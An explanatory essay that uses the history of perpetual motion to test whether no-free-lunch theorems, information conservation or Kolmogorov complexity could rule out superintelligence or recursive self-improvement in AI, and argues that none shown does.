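# Could a law of nature or mathematics rule out highly capable, goal-directed AI?

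## How physics ruled out perpetual motion, and what a matching law about AI would have to do

A perpetual motion machine is a hypothetical device that does useful work forever without an outside supply of energy. Inventors have proposed such machines since at least the twelfth century. Physicists now reject them all without examining the designs, because a working machine would break laws supported by a great deal of other evidence. Some critics of artificial intelligence (AI) think the most ambitious claims made for it should be rejected in the same way. The disputed systems are highly capable and goal-directed, meaning that they choose actions according to how likely those actions are to bring about some outcome. If a law of nature or mathematics ruled out such systems, nobody would need to study each new design, and much of the hope and worry about advanced AI would be unfounded. Several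 theorems and physical limits are candidates for such a law, and the history of perpetual motion shows what standard they would have to meet.

Physicists classify perpetual motion machines by the law each would break. A machine of the first kind would create energy, putting out more as work than it took in. That violates the first law of thermodynamics, the conservation of energy, which states that the total energy of an isolated system stays the same whatever happens inside it. A machine of the second kind would take heat from its surroundings and turn all of it into work, with no other effect. A ship with such an engine could cross the Atlantic on heat from the seawater, leaving a slightly colder wake. Energy would be conserved, but the second law of thermodynamics would be broken. Heat flows unaided only from hotter things to colder ones, and an engine needs that flow between two temperatures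 to run.

### The overbalanced wheel

The classic machine of the first kind is a wheel with shifting weights. The Indian mathematician Bhaskara II described one in the twelfth century, and the French architect Villard de Honnecourt drew another in the thirteenth, with seven hinged mallets around the rim. *Perpetual Motion* (Verance and Dircks, 1916), a catalogue of failed designs, explains the idea behind the many later versions. The weights swing outward, far from the axle, on the descending side and hang closer in on the ascending side. A weight far from the axle turns the wheel harder than the same weight near it, just as a child at the end of a seesaw can lift a heavier one near the middle. The descending side was therefore supposed to always overpower the ascending side.

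To see why it does not, follow a single weight of one kilogram. Suppose that it descends on a circle one metre from the axle and ascends on a circle of half a metre. The work that gravity does on it is its weight, about 9.8 newtons, times the height through which it drops; sideways movement counts for nothing. Going down the outer circle it drops two metres, and gravity supplies 19.6 joules. Coming up the inner circle it rises one metre, which costs 9.8 joules. The inventor sees a profit of 9.8 joules on every turn. But the weight also has to change circles twice. At the bottom of the wheel, moving inward means moving up by half a metre, and at the top, moving outward means moving up by half a metre again. Each shift costs 4.9 joules:

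19.6 − 4.9 − 9.8 − 4.9 = 0

A different path would change the work gravity does on each part of the turn, but not the total. When a mass *m* moves from height *h₁* to height *h₂* by any route, gravity does work *mg*(*h₁* − *h₂*), where *g* is the strength of gravity. After a full turn the weight is back at its starting height, so the total work is zero. The same is true of every other weight on the wheel, however many there are and whatever hinges, slots or chains guide them. Friction and air resistance take a little energy on each turn, so the wheel slows down and stops.

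In 1648 John Wilkins, an English clergyman and a founder of the Royal Society, published a design for a perpetual motion wheel with sixteen weights in two rings. He had thought it infallible until a trial proved him wrong. He then measured how far out to the side of the axle each weight hung. In the figures that Verance and Dircks reprint, the distances on the descending side add up to 24 units for the outer ring and 19 for the inner, and the ascending side gives the same two sums. The descending weights hang further out on average, but there are only seven of them against nine ascending, one of which is in line with the axle and adds nothing to the sum.

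### From a refusal to a law

Wilkins drew no general conclusion from this. He next tried a water screw, which also failed, but he still didn't discourage others from looking. A century and a half later, William Nicholson, who founded a London science journal in 1797, told its readers that the fallacy in any individual plan was easy enough to show, but that a clear general demonstration was still missing. He had a good test for machines driven by weights, which was whether equal masses rise and fall through equal heights in equal times. If they do, nothing drives the wheel. The test didn't apply to machines driven by magnets, chemicals or heat, all of which inventors had tried.

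The Academy of Sciences in Paris had already voted, on 3 May 1775, to receive no more papers on perpetual motion, dividing an angle into three equal parts, or squaring the circle (constructing, with ruler and compass, a square equal in area to a given circle). Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l’Académie*, reconstructed the affair from the manuscript records. The immediate cause was a second paper from a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who had used his own definition of a square root to arrive at a value of 256/81 for pi. The Academy had received more than three hundred papers on squaring the circle since 1686.

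The Academy published a mix of reasons for turning away circle-squarers. Some partial mathematical results pointed towards impossibility, and seventy years of experience had taught the academicians that refuting circle-squarers did not stop them. The Academy also wanted to end a popular rumour of a large government reward, and the obsession had ruined several families. Jacob points out that almost no new theory lay behind the vote. The one exception, Lambert's 1768 proof that pi is not a ratio of whole numbers, had attracted little attention. The proof that nobody can square the circle was not complete until Ferdinand Lindemann's work in 1882.

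The Academy did offer a principle against perpetual motion. It declared such a machine absolutely impossible because a force can produce only an effect equal to its cause, and added that this pursuit too had ruined families. The principle was sound, but nobody had yet shown how to measure cause and effect on one scale when heat or a chemical reaction drove the machine, and the general law of energy conservation came some seventy years later.

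So the refusal came before the law. It was a sensible way to save busy people's time, and it turned out to be right on all three subjects, but an inventor could fairly reply that experts had been wrong before. Verance and Dircks collect examples, including the astronomer Simon Newcomb's warning that heavier-than-air flight would never be of practical value. That reply has some force against a record of failures and a principle not yet tested on heat or chemistry, but very little against the conservation of energy.

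The law developed in stages. In 1824 the French military engineer Sadi Carnot analysed the steam engine as a device that yields work by letting heat pass from a hot body to a cold one. The Museo Galileo credits his book, *Réflexions sur la puissance motrice du feu*, with the first formulation of what became the second law. In its later form, Carnot's result limits the share of heat that any engine can convert into work to 1 − *T*(cold)/*T*(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300 kelvin can convert at most 40 per cent. An engine that draws heat only from its surroundings has the same temperature on both sides, so its limit is zero, and no machine of the second kind can work, whatever its design. Carnot's own argument, however, assumed that perpetual motion was impossible. He reasoned that an engine better than the ideal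 one could drive the ideal one backwards, and the pair would then produce work from nothing.

In the 1840s Julius Robert Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that energy changes form, between motion, heat, electricity and chemical energy, while the total stays the same. Helmholtz, like Carnot, reasoned from the impossibility of perpetual motion, but Joule's measurements did not depend on that assumption. He let falling weights turn paddles in a tank of water and found that a given amount of work always produced the same amount of heat. Physicists could then test the law in experiments that didn't involve perpetual motion machines, and the impossibility of such machines followed from the law.

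The mathematician Emmy Noether gave a deeper reason in 1915. She proved that for every continuous symmetry of the laws governing a physical system, meaning a smooth change that leaves those laws the same, there is a quantity that the system conserves. When the laws stay the same over time, that quantity is energy, so a wheel that created energy would require laws of physics that change over time.

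### Four conditions

Four features made the exclusion of the perpetual motion wheel so complete, and a law that ruled out AI in the same way would need all of them.

One requirement is evidence independent of the failures the law is meant to explain. The evidence for energy conservation comes from heated water, chemical reactions and colliding bodies, and a person could accept it without having heard of an overbalanced wheel. If the only evidence were that such wheels had always failed, using the law to explain their failure would be circular. A supposed law about AI whose only evidence was the shortcomings of AI so far would carry no more weight than the Academy's seventy years of failed circle-squarings. In mathematics the independent support is a proof, which is a demanding standard. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson said that an argument by the AI researcher François Chollet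 came nowhere near computer science's standard for showing something impossible.

The law must also cover every mechanism. The calculation for the wheel used no facts about hinges, so it applies equally to mallets, rolling balls and tubes of mercury. Conservation of energy also rules out perpetual motion machines that use magnets or chemical reactions. Many true theorems are narrower. For example, no procedure using only a compass and an unmarked ruler can divide every angle into three equal parts, but two marks on the ruler make it possible. A theorem about one type of learning program or chip may be just as easy to get around.

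The law must also set a limit that the claimed machine would have to exceed. For the wheel, the limit is zero net work per turn, and a wheel that kept turning against friction would need more than zero. This condition is the easiest to forget, because a limit can be real and still be far beyond anything the machine would need to do. For example, nothing can travel faster than light, but that limit has never constrained car makers. Someone who cites a limit against AI therefore also has to argue that the AI under discussion would need to exceed it.

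Finally, the law must have no existing counterexample. Nobody has found a wheel that runs without a source of energy, and apparent exceptions have turned out to have one. James Cox's eighteenth-century clock ran on changes in air pressure. Charles Redheffer's machine, which people paid to see in Philadelphia and New York around 1812, was driven by a belt that led through a wall to an attic, where a man turned a crank. A law that no physical system can have general intelligence and pursue goals already has a counterexample in human beings. Its defenders would have to explain why brains are exempt, and their case against AI would depend mostly on that explanation.

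### What exactly the law is supposed to exclude

In 2022 the psychologist Steven Pinker compared superintelligence, an AI that clearly outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, to a perpetual motion machine. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, an exchange published by Aaronson, he grants that people can define either one, and might even recognise superintelligence on sight, but argues that this does not make it physically possible. He thinks the word lumps many separate mechanisms into one imaginary quantity, as "superpower" does in comic books, where Superman has abilities that no dose of steroids could give an athlete.

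Aaronson replied that the width of the birth canal, the need to move about and a tight energy budget all limited the size of the human brain, and that evolution never selected it for algebraic number theory. So there is no reason to think that brains are near the limit of what physics allows, and Pinker names no law in the exchange that would set such a limit. His better comparison is to the nuclear-powered vacuum cleaner, which people forecast in the 1960s but which never arrived. He says it was physically possible but very hard to make and of doubtful use, so the comparison supports an argument about engineering and demand, which would have to be defended on those grounds.

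Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher at Cambridge, made the analogy more forcefully in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (November 2025). He asks readers to imagine that every large car manufacturer in 1925 was investing in the promise of a car that needs no fuel, and wonders whether the billions Mark Zuckerberg is putting into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. He expects AI to change the world as much as the car did, but he calls the promise of superintelligence "just as silly as the promise of perpetual motion". He looks to the thermodynamics of information for a law that would show this, and says the work is far from complete.

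In a footnote, Lawrence then changes the claim, writing that, strictly speaking, the equivalent of perpetual motion is investing in a "superintelligence singularity". The singularity usually means a runaway process of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design or training and each improved version makes the next. A law might well rule out that process and still permit a machine that is merely better than people at intellectual work. There are at least four different things that such a law might be meant to rule out.

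Human-level AI would match people across the range of intellectual tasks. The human brain already performs at that level, so no law could rule it out entirely. A law could at most rule out reaching it by a particular method or with a practical amount of resources.

Superintelligence has no such living example, but by definition it only has to be clearly better than the best humans, not perfect. A law against it would have to set a limit in the fairly narrow range between the best human performance and anything clearly better, for nearly every kind of intellectual task.

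An all-knowing or unlimited machine is much easier to rule out, and several well-established results do so. These results don't rule out the other targets, because a machine could outperform a human without predicting everything or solving every problem. Many impossibility arguments rule out the unlimited machine but are presented as ruling out superintelligence.

Self-improvement with no outside input is the target most like the perpetual motion wheel, because both would be closed systems that produce more than was put into them. Actual AI systems draw electricity, and their developers supply them with data and experimental results, so they are not closed systems. Two centuries ago, Nicholson distinguished perpetual motion machines from machines driven from outside, such as a mill that runs on a river or a clock that runs on changes of temperature. Such machines may run for as long as their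 parts last, but they only pass on motion that they get from elsewhere.

Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* distinguishes the question of how much more capable than humans AI could become from the question of how easily it could get there. A law that made development slow and expensive would matter a great deal to investors and governments, but it would not rule out highly capable AI.

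A weather-forecasting program may be very capable without pursuing a goal, whereas a chess program chooses moves to improve its chance of winning. A law could therefore permit high capability but prevent a highly capable system from holding to a goal and acting on it. Such a law would again have to allow for people, who pursue goals for decades, though not very consistently.

### Bits, entropy and worst-case results

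Most of the candidate laws come from information theory, thermodynamics and the theory of computation, and they share a few terms. A *bit* is the information needed to tell which of two equally likely possibilities is true. Finding out which of eight equally likely boxes holds a coin takes three bits, because three yes-or-no answers narrow the eight boxes to four, then two, then one.

*Entropy* measures how many states a system might be in, given what is known about it. For the eight boxes it is three bits, and it falls to zero once somebody finds the coin. If the possibilities are not equally likely, the entropy is lower. The formula is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which multiplies the probability *p* of each possibility by its logarithm to base 2, adds up the results and reverses the sign. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47,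 because a guess of "heads" is usually right. Physicists use the same measure, in other units, for the arrangements of molecules that fit a given temperature and pressure. Under the second law, the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, apart from tiny chance fluctuations. A machine of the second kind would turn energy from the random motion of many molecules into the orderly motion of one shaft. Far fewer arrangements fit the result, so entropy would fall.

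A *worst-case result* is a theorem that no method solves every problem in some class, but it does not imply that any given problem in the class is hard. One example concerns the trisection of the angle, which the Academy banned along with perpetual motion. No ruler-and-compass method trisects every angle, but a right angle is easy to trisect, because a third of it is 30 degrees, which can be constructed by bisecting a corner of an equilateral triangle. The theorem would never hinder someone who only needed to trisect right angles. Conservation of energy, by contrast, rules out perpetual motion for each overbalanced wheel individually.

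## The no-free-lunch theorems as a conservation law for learning

The no-free-lunch theorems have been described as a conservation law, and compared with perpetual motion, almost from the start. They concern machine learning, in which a program studies examples with known answers and then predicts the answers for new cases. Schaffer (1994), in *A Conservation Law for Generalization Performance*, proved that better-than-chance prediction in some situations must be "offset by an equal degree of negative performance in others". He seems to have made the comparison with perpetual motion himself. Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, quote him as writing that a learner with at least mildly better-than-chance performance "is like a perpetual motion machine". They add, in square brackets, that the learner has no specific information about its problem. The sentence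 needs some such condition because many programs beat chance at particular tasks. Schaffer's law rules out only a learner that beats chance over all possible tasks taken together.

David Wolpert, now a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, proved closely related theorems in the same years and published the best-known version in 1996. He credits the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that past experience, however regular, gives no logical guarantee about unobserved cases.

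### Three inputs and eight functions

A small case shows how the theorem works. Suppose an unknown rule labels each of three inputs 0 or 1. There are eight possible rules, or functions, and each can be written as three digits, from 000 to 111. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the third. One learner, the copier, always repeats the second label, and another, the contrarian, always guesses the opposite.

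| Labels seen | Functions that fit | Copier is right on | Contrarian is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 000, 001 | 000 | 001 |
| 0, 1 | 010, 011 | 011 | 010 |
| 1, 0 | 100, 101 | 100 | 101 |
| 1, 1 | 110, 111 | 111 | 110 |

In every row, two functions fit what the learner has seen but disagree about the third input. Any guess is right for one of them and wrong for the other, so every learner is right on exactly four of the eight functions, whatever its method. If a correct guess counts as half a point above chance and a wrong one as half a point below, each learner's total is zero, just as gravity does zero net work on a weight over a full turn of the wheel.

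The learners have the same distribution of scores, as well as the same average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method gets all three predictions right in one history, two right in three histories, one right in another three, and none right in the last, so the methods differ only in which histories produce which scores.

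Wolpert's theorem extends this to any finite number of inputs and to labels that are partly random. If every possible situation has equal weight, each learner's expected error on cases outside its training examples is exactly one half. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, and he applied this to cross-validation, a standard way to choose between prediction methods by testing them on held-back examples and keeping the one that does best. Anti-cross-validation runs the same test but keeps the method that does worst. According to Wolpert, nobody can justify choosing cross-validation over anti-cross-validation without assuming something about the world.

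### Search, and the effect of shuffling

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for search. A search method looks for an input to a function that gives a good value, such as a wing shape with low drag. It tries inputs one at a time and uses the values so far to pick the next. If methods never repeat an input and have no other information about the function, then for any score and any number of tries, every method earns that score on the same number of functions.

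The search methods can tie on a much smaller set than all possible functions. *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004) describes a sharper 2001 version of the theorem. If the functions in a set are equally likely, all search methods tie if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*, meaning that shuffling which input gets which value always produces a function in the set. The functions 001, 010 and 100 form a closed set, because shuffling only moves the 1. Finding that 1 takes two tries on average, whatever order the inputs are tried in. In general, if *n* inputs out of *N* are good and nothing indicates where they are, finding one takes (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) tries on average. With one good input in a million, any method needs about half a million tries on average, which is a severe limit wherever the condition holds.

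It fails for the functions whose labels never decrease from left to right: 000, 001, 011 and 111. This set contains 001 but not 010, so it is not closed. A searcher looking for a 1 finds it on the first try in three of the four cases by starting with the last input, in two by starting with the middle one, and in only one by starting with the first. The two learners no longer tie either, since the copier is right on three functions and the contrarian on one. Knowing that labels never decrease therefore helps only a method that uses this knowledge. A searcher who starts with the first input does worse than one who picks an input at random.

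Igel and Toussaint also counted the closed sets. Shuffling never changes how many 1s a function has, so the eight functions fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains either all or none of each group, so 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four inputs the count is 31 out of 65,535, and with ten it is 2,047 out of roughly 10³⁰⁸.

Such counts treat every set of functions as equally likely, the kind of assumption that critics dislike in the original theorem. Igel and Toussaint's argument from structure is stronger. In most real problems, some inputs are close to each other, and this restricts the values the function can take at those inputs. If the highest point of a landscape is never next to the lowest, the set of possible landscapes is not closed under shuffling, because some shuffle would bring the two points together. Igel and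 Toussaint then extended the theorem to functions with unequal probabilities. All search methods perform equally well on average if and only if any two functions that are shuffles of each other are equally probable, and a probability distribution chosen at random meets that condition with probability zero.

The condition for learning differs from the one for search. The set containing only 000 and 111 is closed under permutation, so a searcher gains nothing by choosing where to start. But a learner that has seen two labels can predict the third without error. For all learners to perform equally well, every function must have an equally likely counterpart with the same labels on the examples seen and reversed labels on the rest.

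The no-free-lunch theorems resemble Noether's theorem in that a symmetry guarantees that some total stays fixed, and without the symmetry the guarantee lapses. But physicists have good evidence that the laws of physics don't change over time, whereas the shuffling symmetry is plainly false of the real world. If it were true, a photograph with its dots scattered at random would be as common as the photograph itself, and the temperature at noon would be no guide to the temperature a minute later. The theorems also balance a learner's success on one problem only against its failure on others, most of which may never come up.

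### Whether real problems are like random ones

Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995) made this objection in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, a year after Schaffer's paper. They accept that the law is true, but object that it adds up performance over all functions without considering how probable each one is, so the total is essentially zero by definition. Giving all functions equal weight amounts to assuming that nobody can learn anything, because the next label is still fifty-fifty after any number of examples. If each function is instead weighted by its probability, as they propose, performance is conserved only if the universe has certain symmetries, which they see no reason to expect.

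Wolpert wrote that some algorithms do better in practice because the real world favours some functions over others. But he demanded a formal justification, without assumptions, for preferring one algorithm to another. He argued that anyone who says the real distribution suits their favourite algorithm has to prove it, because just as many distributions would suit a rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that counting distributions again assumes equal weights, this time over distributions instead of functions, and that Wolpert has to justify that assumption. They have the better case, but the existence of capable AI doesn't depend on who is right. Hume's problem is how to justify relying on patterns, but a machine can rely on them without that justification as long as they exist.

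Several researchers have checked whether they are. Thornton (1999), in *There is No Free Lunch but the Starter is Cheap*, took sixteen data sets commonly used in machine learning research and calculated the share of cases that belonged to the same class as their nearest neighbour. The average was 85 per cent. For a parity problem, in which changing any binary digit flips the answer, the figure is zero. The measure is a little generous, since a data set in which almost every case belongs to one class would score high without any interesting pattern, but random labels split evenly between two classes would score about 50 per cent.

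A more general measure of pattern is how much the data can be compressed without loss. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating 0s and 1s have a very short program, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the full list. The chance that random data can be compressed by 100 bits or more is less than one in 10²⁹. *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, an essay from the 1990s, summarizes the consequence as "no learning without compressibility".

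Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, tested this on real data by using trained neural networks as compressors. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 90 per cent, storing that label takes about 0.15 bits, compared with one bit for a coin toss. They also count the size of the compressed network, so a network that memorised the labels would save no space. The labels of most of their tables of data and two standard collections of small photographs still took up far less space than random labels would. This rules out, with extremely high confidence, that these labels came from the uniform distribution in Wolpert's theorem.

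Goldblum and colleagues also asked whether each field needs its own kind of learner, as people often conclude from the theorems. They applied networks designed for images to tables about advertising clicks and airline delays, turning each column into a pixel. The networks predicted well even though the tables have no spatial structure. The researchers attribute almost all of this to a general bias towards simple patterns. Language models have the same bias. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, gave number sequences exponentially lower probabilities the longer their shortest formula was, and its largest version, with 175 billion parameters, had a stronger bias towards simple sequences than much smaller versions did. Even untrained versions of the older GPT-2, with random parameters, produced simpler sequences on average than coin tosses would.

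The need for a human expert to choose the right learner is also a weak obstacle, because a program can make the choice. Suppose it tries 100 million candidate models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that, with more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error on fresh data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back examples, so luck could have improved its score only slightly. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

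People choose which data to collect, usually because they expect to find a pattern, so none of these experiments used a fair sample of everything in the universe. *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor* had pointed out in 1996 that people define learning tasks for a purpose and don't draw them at random from all possible tasks. This bias would seriously weaken a claim about the universe as a whole, but it matters much less for AI, because the systems in dispute would work on the kinds of problems people care about.

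### The theorems as an argument against general intelligence

François Chollet used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue against an intelligence explosion, or runaway self-improvement. He argued that no problem-solving algorithm can beat chance across all possible problems, so intelligence only makes sense in relation to a particular kind of problem, and general intelligence does not exist. He included human intelligence in this, describing it as specialised in the problem of being human.

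In the same year, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel argued against superintelligence, relying less on the mathematics. He granted that the theorems cover all possible problems regardless of how likely each is, and proposed a looser principle that any gain in one ability brings a loss in another. He compared superintelligence to an organism fitter than every other in every environment, which would have to withstand more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. He argued that such an organism could never evolve, and that similarly no single brain or network could do all of the following: play perfect Go, factor enormous numbers, bluff at poker and plan world domination. Specialists would always outdo a generalist. Hoel has since acknowledged that single systems now do well at many tasks, and he expects AI of roughly human generality in his lifetime, though still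 not superintelligence.

Mind Matters' *The Search for the Universal Algorithm Continues* (2021) discusses a project at Google's DeepMind to build an AI that could generate any desired algorithm. It calls this essentially equivalent to the search for a perpetual motion machine, with the no-free-lunch theorems taking the role of energy conservation.

Human beings are a problem for all these arguments. Averaged over every possible function, a person predicts no better than a lizard or a coin toss. Yet people outperform lizards at an enormous range of tasks, and human programmers write useful software without being able to write every possible program. If the theorems allow people to do so much better than lizards on the problems that actually arise, they can't rule out a machine that does better than people on the same problems. Even if human intelligence is specialised, as Chollet says, a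 superintelligence would only have to be better at the same speciality, and the theorems don't limit how much better it could be.

The theorems allow one algorithm to be slightly better than another in most circumstances if it is far worse in the rest, as the Santa Fe Institute explains. Suppose there are only three problems, and one method scores 2, 3 and 1 on them while another scores 1, 2 and 3. Both have the same collection of scores, as the theorems require, but the first method wins on two of the three problems.

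*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online explainer, summarises a reply to Chollet by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, who argues that making plans or inventing technology in the real world is a very different task from guessing a randomly generated function. According to the explainer, the theorem does not rule out an AI equivalent to all the world's researchers, thinking a thousand times faster, able to copy themselves at will, and producing brilliant papers in every field every few minutes. A reader comments that an intelligence only has to work in our universe, even though nobody can make one that works in all possible universes.

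Hoel's looser principle doesn't rest on the theorem, so it needs a separate answer. Abilities do trade off against each other, but only in a system that is already close to the limit of what is possible. An athlete at the peak of training may have to choose between sprints and marathons, whereas someone who has never exercised can improve at both. Hoel gives no evidence that human brains are near such a limit, and Aaronson's points about the birth canal and the brain's energy supply suggest that they are not. A computer also avoids some of the trade-offs that an organism faces. An orca has to take its whole body everywhere, but a computer can load a Go program when it needs one and remove it afterwards. Even within the mathematics, doing better in some cases doesn't always mean doing worse in others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless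 sequences of 0s and 1s. For each computable prediction method that Belot considers, another succeeds in all the same cases and in some further ones, so there is no best method in that setting.

### No learner without a bias

One part of the no-free-lunch results doesn't depend on giving all functions equal weight. For any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation where it does badly and another learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a standard textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David. In that version, if a learner sees examples of at most half the possible cases, there is a task on which its expected error is at least a quarter, even counting the cases it has seen, while another learner makes no errors.

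Such a situation is easy to construct for a program that predicts a sequence of 0s and 1s. If we run the program before choosing each digit, and always choose the opposite of what it predicts, it will be wrong every time. A second program that contained a copy of the first could predict the whole sequence by reversing the first program's predictions. There is no apparent reason why natural processes would produce sequences that defeat a particular predictor in this way, but a human or machine opponent who knows how the predictor works might.

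It follows that every successful learner has an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some patterns over others that fit the same data. The copier's bias is to predict that the last label will continue. A learner with no preference would have no reason to guess 0 rather than 1 for any new case, and could only memorise. The theorems show why a learner needs an inductive bias, so Goldblum and colleagues go too far when they say that the theorems should play no part in discussions of it. They are right that the necessary bias can be modest. They note that a nearly state-of-the-art vision model fits into 280 characters of code, and a preference for simple patterns is useful in many unrelated fields.

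A bias also doesn't have to be permanent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a *model*, meaning a set of candidate patterns that the user thinks worth considering. The theorems apply to methods that take only data. Once someone has chosen a model, we can prove using learning theory that some ways of using it are better than others. Relative to that model, cross-validation is justified over its perverse opposite. But if none of the candidate patterns is close to the truth, even the best of them will predict badly.

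A claim to have built a learner that needs no bias and works on every possible problem should be treated like a claim to have built a perpetual motion machine. Strauss and Balasubramanian, in *No Free Lunch*, suspect that a great many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how they got around the theorem. An ordinary AI system gets around it because its programmers, or the data from its earlier training, supplied a bias that suits the world. Dembski has argued that finding a suitable bias takes at least as much information as the bias saves, and participants in the debate over whether human-level learning is intractable disagree about how large a bias it requires. The no-free-lunch theorems themselves settle neither question.

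## The claim that information is conserved, and whether it blocks self-improvement

An AI that improves its own design, then uses the better design to find the next improvement, seems to get more out of the process than anybody put in. The inventors of overbalanced wheels, a kind of perpetual motion machine, also expected each turn to drive the next with energy left over. Neil Lawrence's footnote in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* compares this runaway self-improvement to perpetual motion. The comparison would be exact if intelligence, or the knowledge behind it, were a quantity that no closed process could increase. Information is the obvious candidate for such a quantity, because mathematicians have proved that in certain senses it cannot increase.

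*ACI 4 Seed AI is the new perpetual motion machine* makes the comparison without relying on information. It argues that an AI cannot preserve its goals through repeated rewriting, but allows that self-improvement may continue with altered goals. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* quotes an argument that does rely on information, from a Twitter user called Anton. Anton defines intelligence as the ability to make correct predictions about the world, and observes that every predicting program has a Kolmogorov complexity, or minimum length. Since no program can print another that is much more complex than itself, Anton concludes that recursive self-improvement is impossible.

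### The data processing inequality

The best-established of these laws concerns *mutual information*, written *I*(*X*;*Y*), which is the number of bits that *Y* reveals about *X*. Take the coin hidden in one of eight boxes, with an entropy of three bits, and let *X* be the box. A truthful witness reports only whether the coin is in the first four boxes or the last four. The report, *Y*, leaves four possibilities, or two bits, so it has revealed one bit. Now someone who has never seen the boxes studies the report and writes down a conclusion, *Z*. According to the data processing inequality,

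*I*(*X*;*Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*;*Y*)

so the conclusion cannot reveal more than one bit about the coin, however clever its author is. The proof counts the information that *Y* and *Z* jointly give about *X* in two ways:

*I*(*X*;*Y*) + *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) = *I*(*X*;*Z*) + *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*)

The term *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is the information *Z* adds about *X* for someone who already knows *Y*. It is zero because *Z* depends only on *Y* and possibly on dice rolls independent of the coin. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

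This resembles the conservation of energy more than anything in the no-free-lunch theorems does. It doesn't assume that all problems are equally likely, and it holds whether a person, a neural network or a superintelligence does the processing.

The limit applies only to what is computed from *Y* alone. A program that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate also has a second input, its knowledge of what digits look like, learned from thousands of other plates. It may therefore recover digits that nobody could read in the photograph, and this does not violate the limit. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, include such background knowledge in their version of the limit. A learner's output cannot contain more information about an unknown mechanism than its observations and background knowledge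 contain together.

The inequality also doesn't indicate how close a learner already is to the limit. Zenil and colleagues illustrate this with a long list of zeros containing a single 1, and the eight boxes can illustrate it too. Suppose the boxes all stand open on a table, so that the scene contains the full three bits, but a searcher has time to look into only a few. Looking into one box yields 0.54 bits on average. Four boxes yield two bits, and seven yield all three, since the coin must be in the eighth if the seven are empty. The searcher learns more by doing more work on the same data, while the limit stays at three bits.

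Calculation can show people something they didn't know, just as looking can. Anyone given the number 8,633 has complete information, in the sense of the inequality, about its two prime factors, but most people would need a few minutes to find that they are 89 and 97.

### Levin's version, and why it does not save Anton's argument

Beginning in the 1970s, the computer scientist Leonid Levin proved similar results for individual objects, such as a particular file, where the data processing inequality deals with averages over random variables. The simplest result of this kind says that if a program *p* turns *x* into *y*, then a description of *x* followed by *p* is also a description of *y*. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then

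*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*p*) + a small constant

Levin's theorems extend this to the information that one object contains about another, and to processes that use chance. Roughly, the probability that a random process gains *m* bits about a particular object is at most 2⁻ᵐ. Gaining ten bits by luck is about as likely as guessing ten coin tosses in a row.

Anton is therefore right that a program cannot print a much more complex one without further input. But it is a mistake to measure intelligence by Kolmogorov complexity, because it ignores running time. A perfect chess program would fit on a few pages, since it only has to follow every legal continuation to the end of the game and choose a move that does best against the best replies. No computer could finish running it before the stars burned out. A program that plays superbly within seconds may fill a far larger file, but its Kolmogorov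 complexity need not be much greater than that of the code that trained it, because "run this code for so many steps" fully describes it. So one program can write a far more capable one without breaking Levin's law.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* makes the same objection, that the measure focuses on what would happen given infinite time. It also accepts that Anton is partly right, since if someone tosses a coin and hides it, nobody else can learn how it landed by building a more intelligent successor. But people who expect recursive self-improvement don't need that to be possible, because they can point to all the inferences an AI has not yet drawn from what it already knows.

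### Dembski's law and the treasure map

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, has proposed a more ambitious law. He is a leading figure in the intelligent design movement, whose members argue that living things show signs of an intelligent designer, and he developed the law with the engineer Robert Marks as an argument against Darwinian accounts of evolution. A 2025 monograph in the journal *BIO-Complexity* sets it out at length. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, which announces the monograph, Dembski likens the law to the second law of thermodynamics. In *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information*, an episode of the podcast Intelligent Design the Future, he notes that patent offices reject perpetual motion machines although nobody has tried every possible one, and he claims a similar role for his own law.

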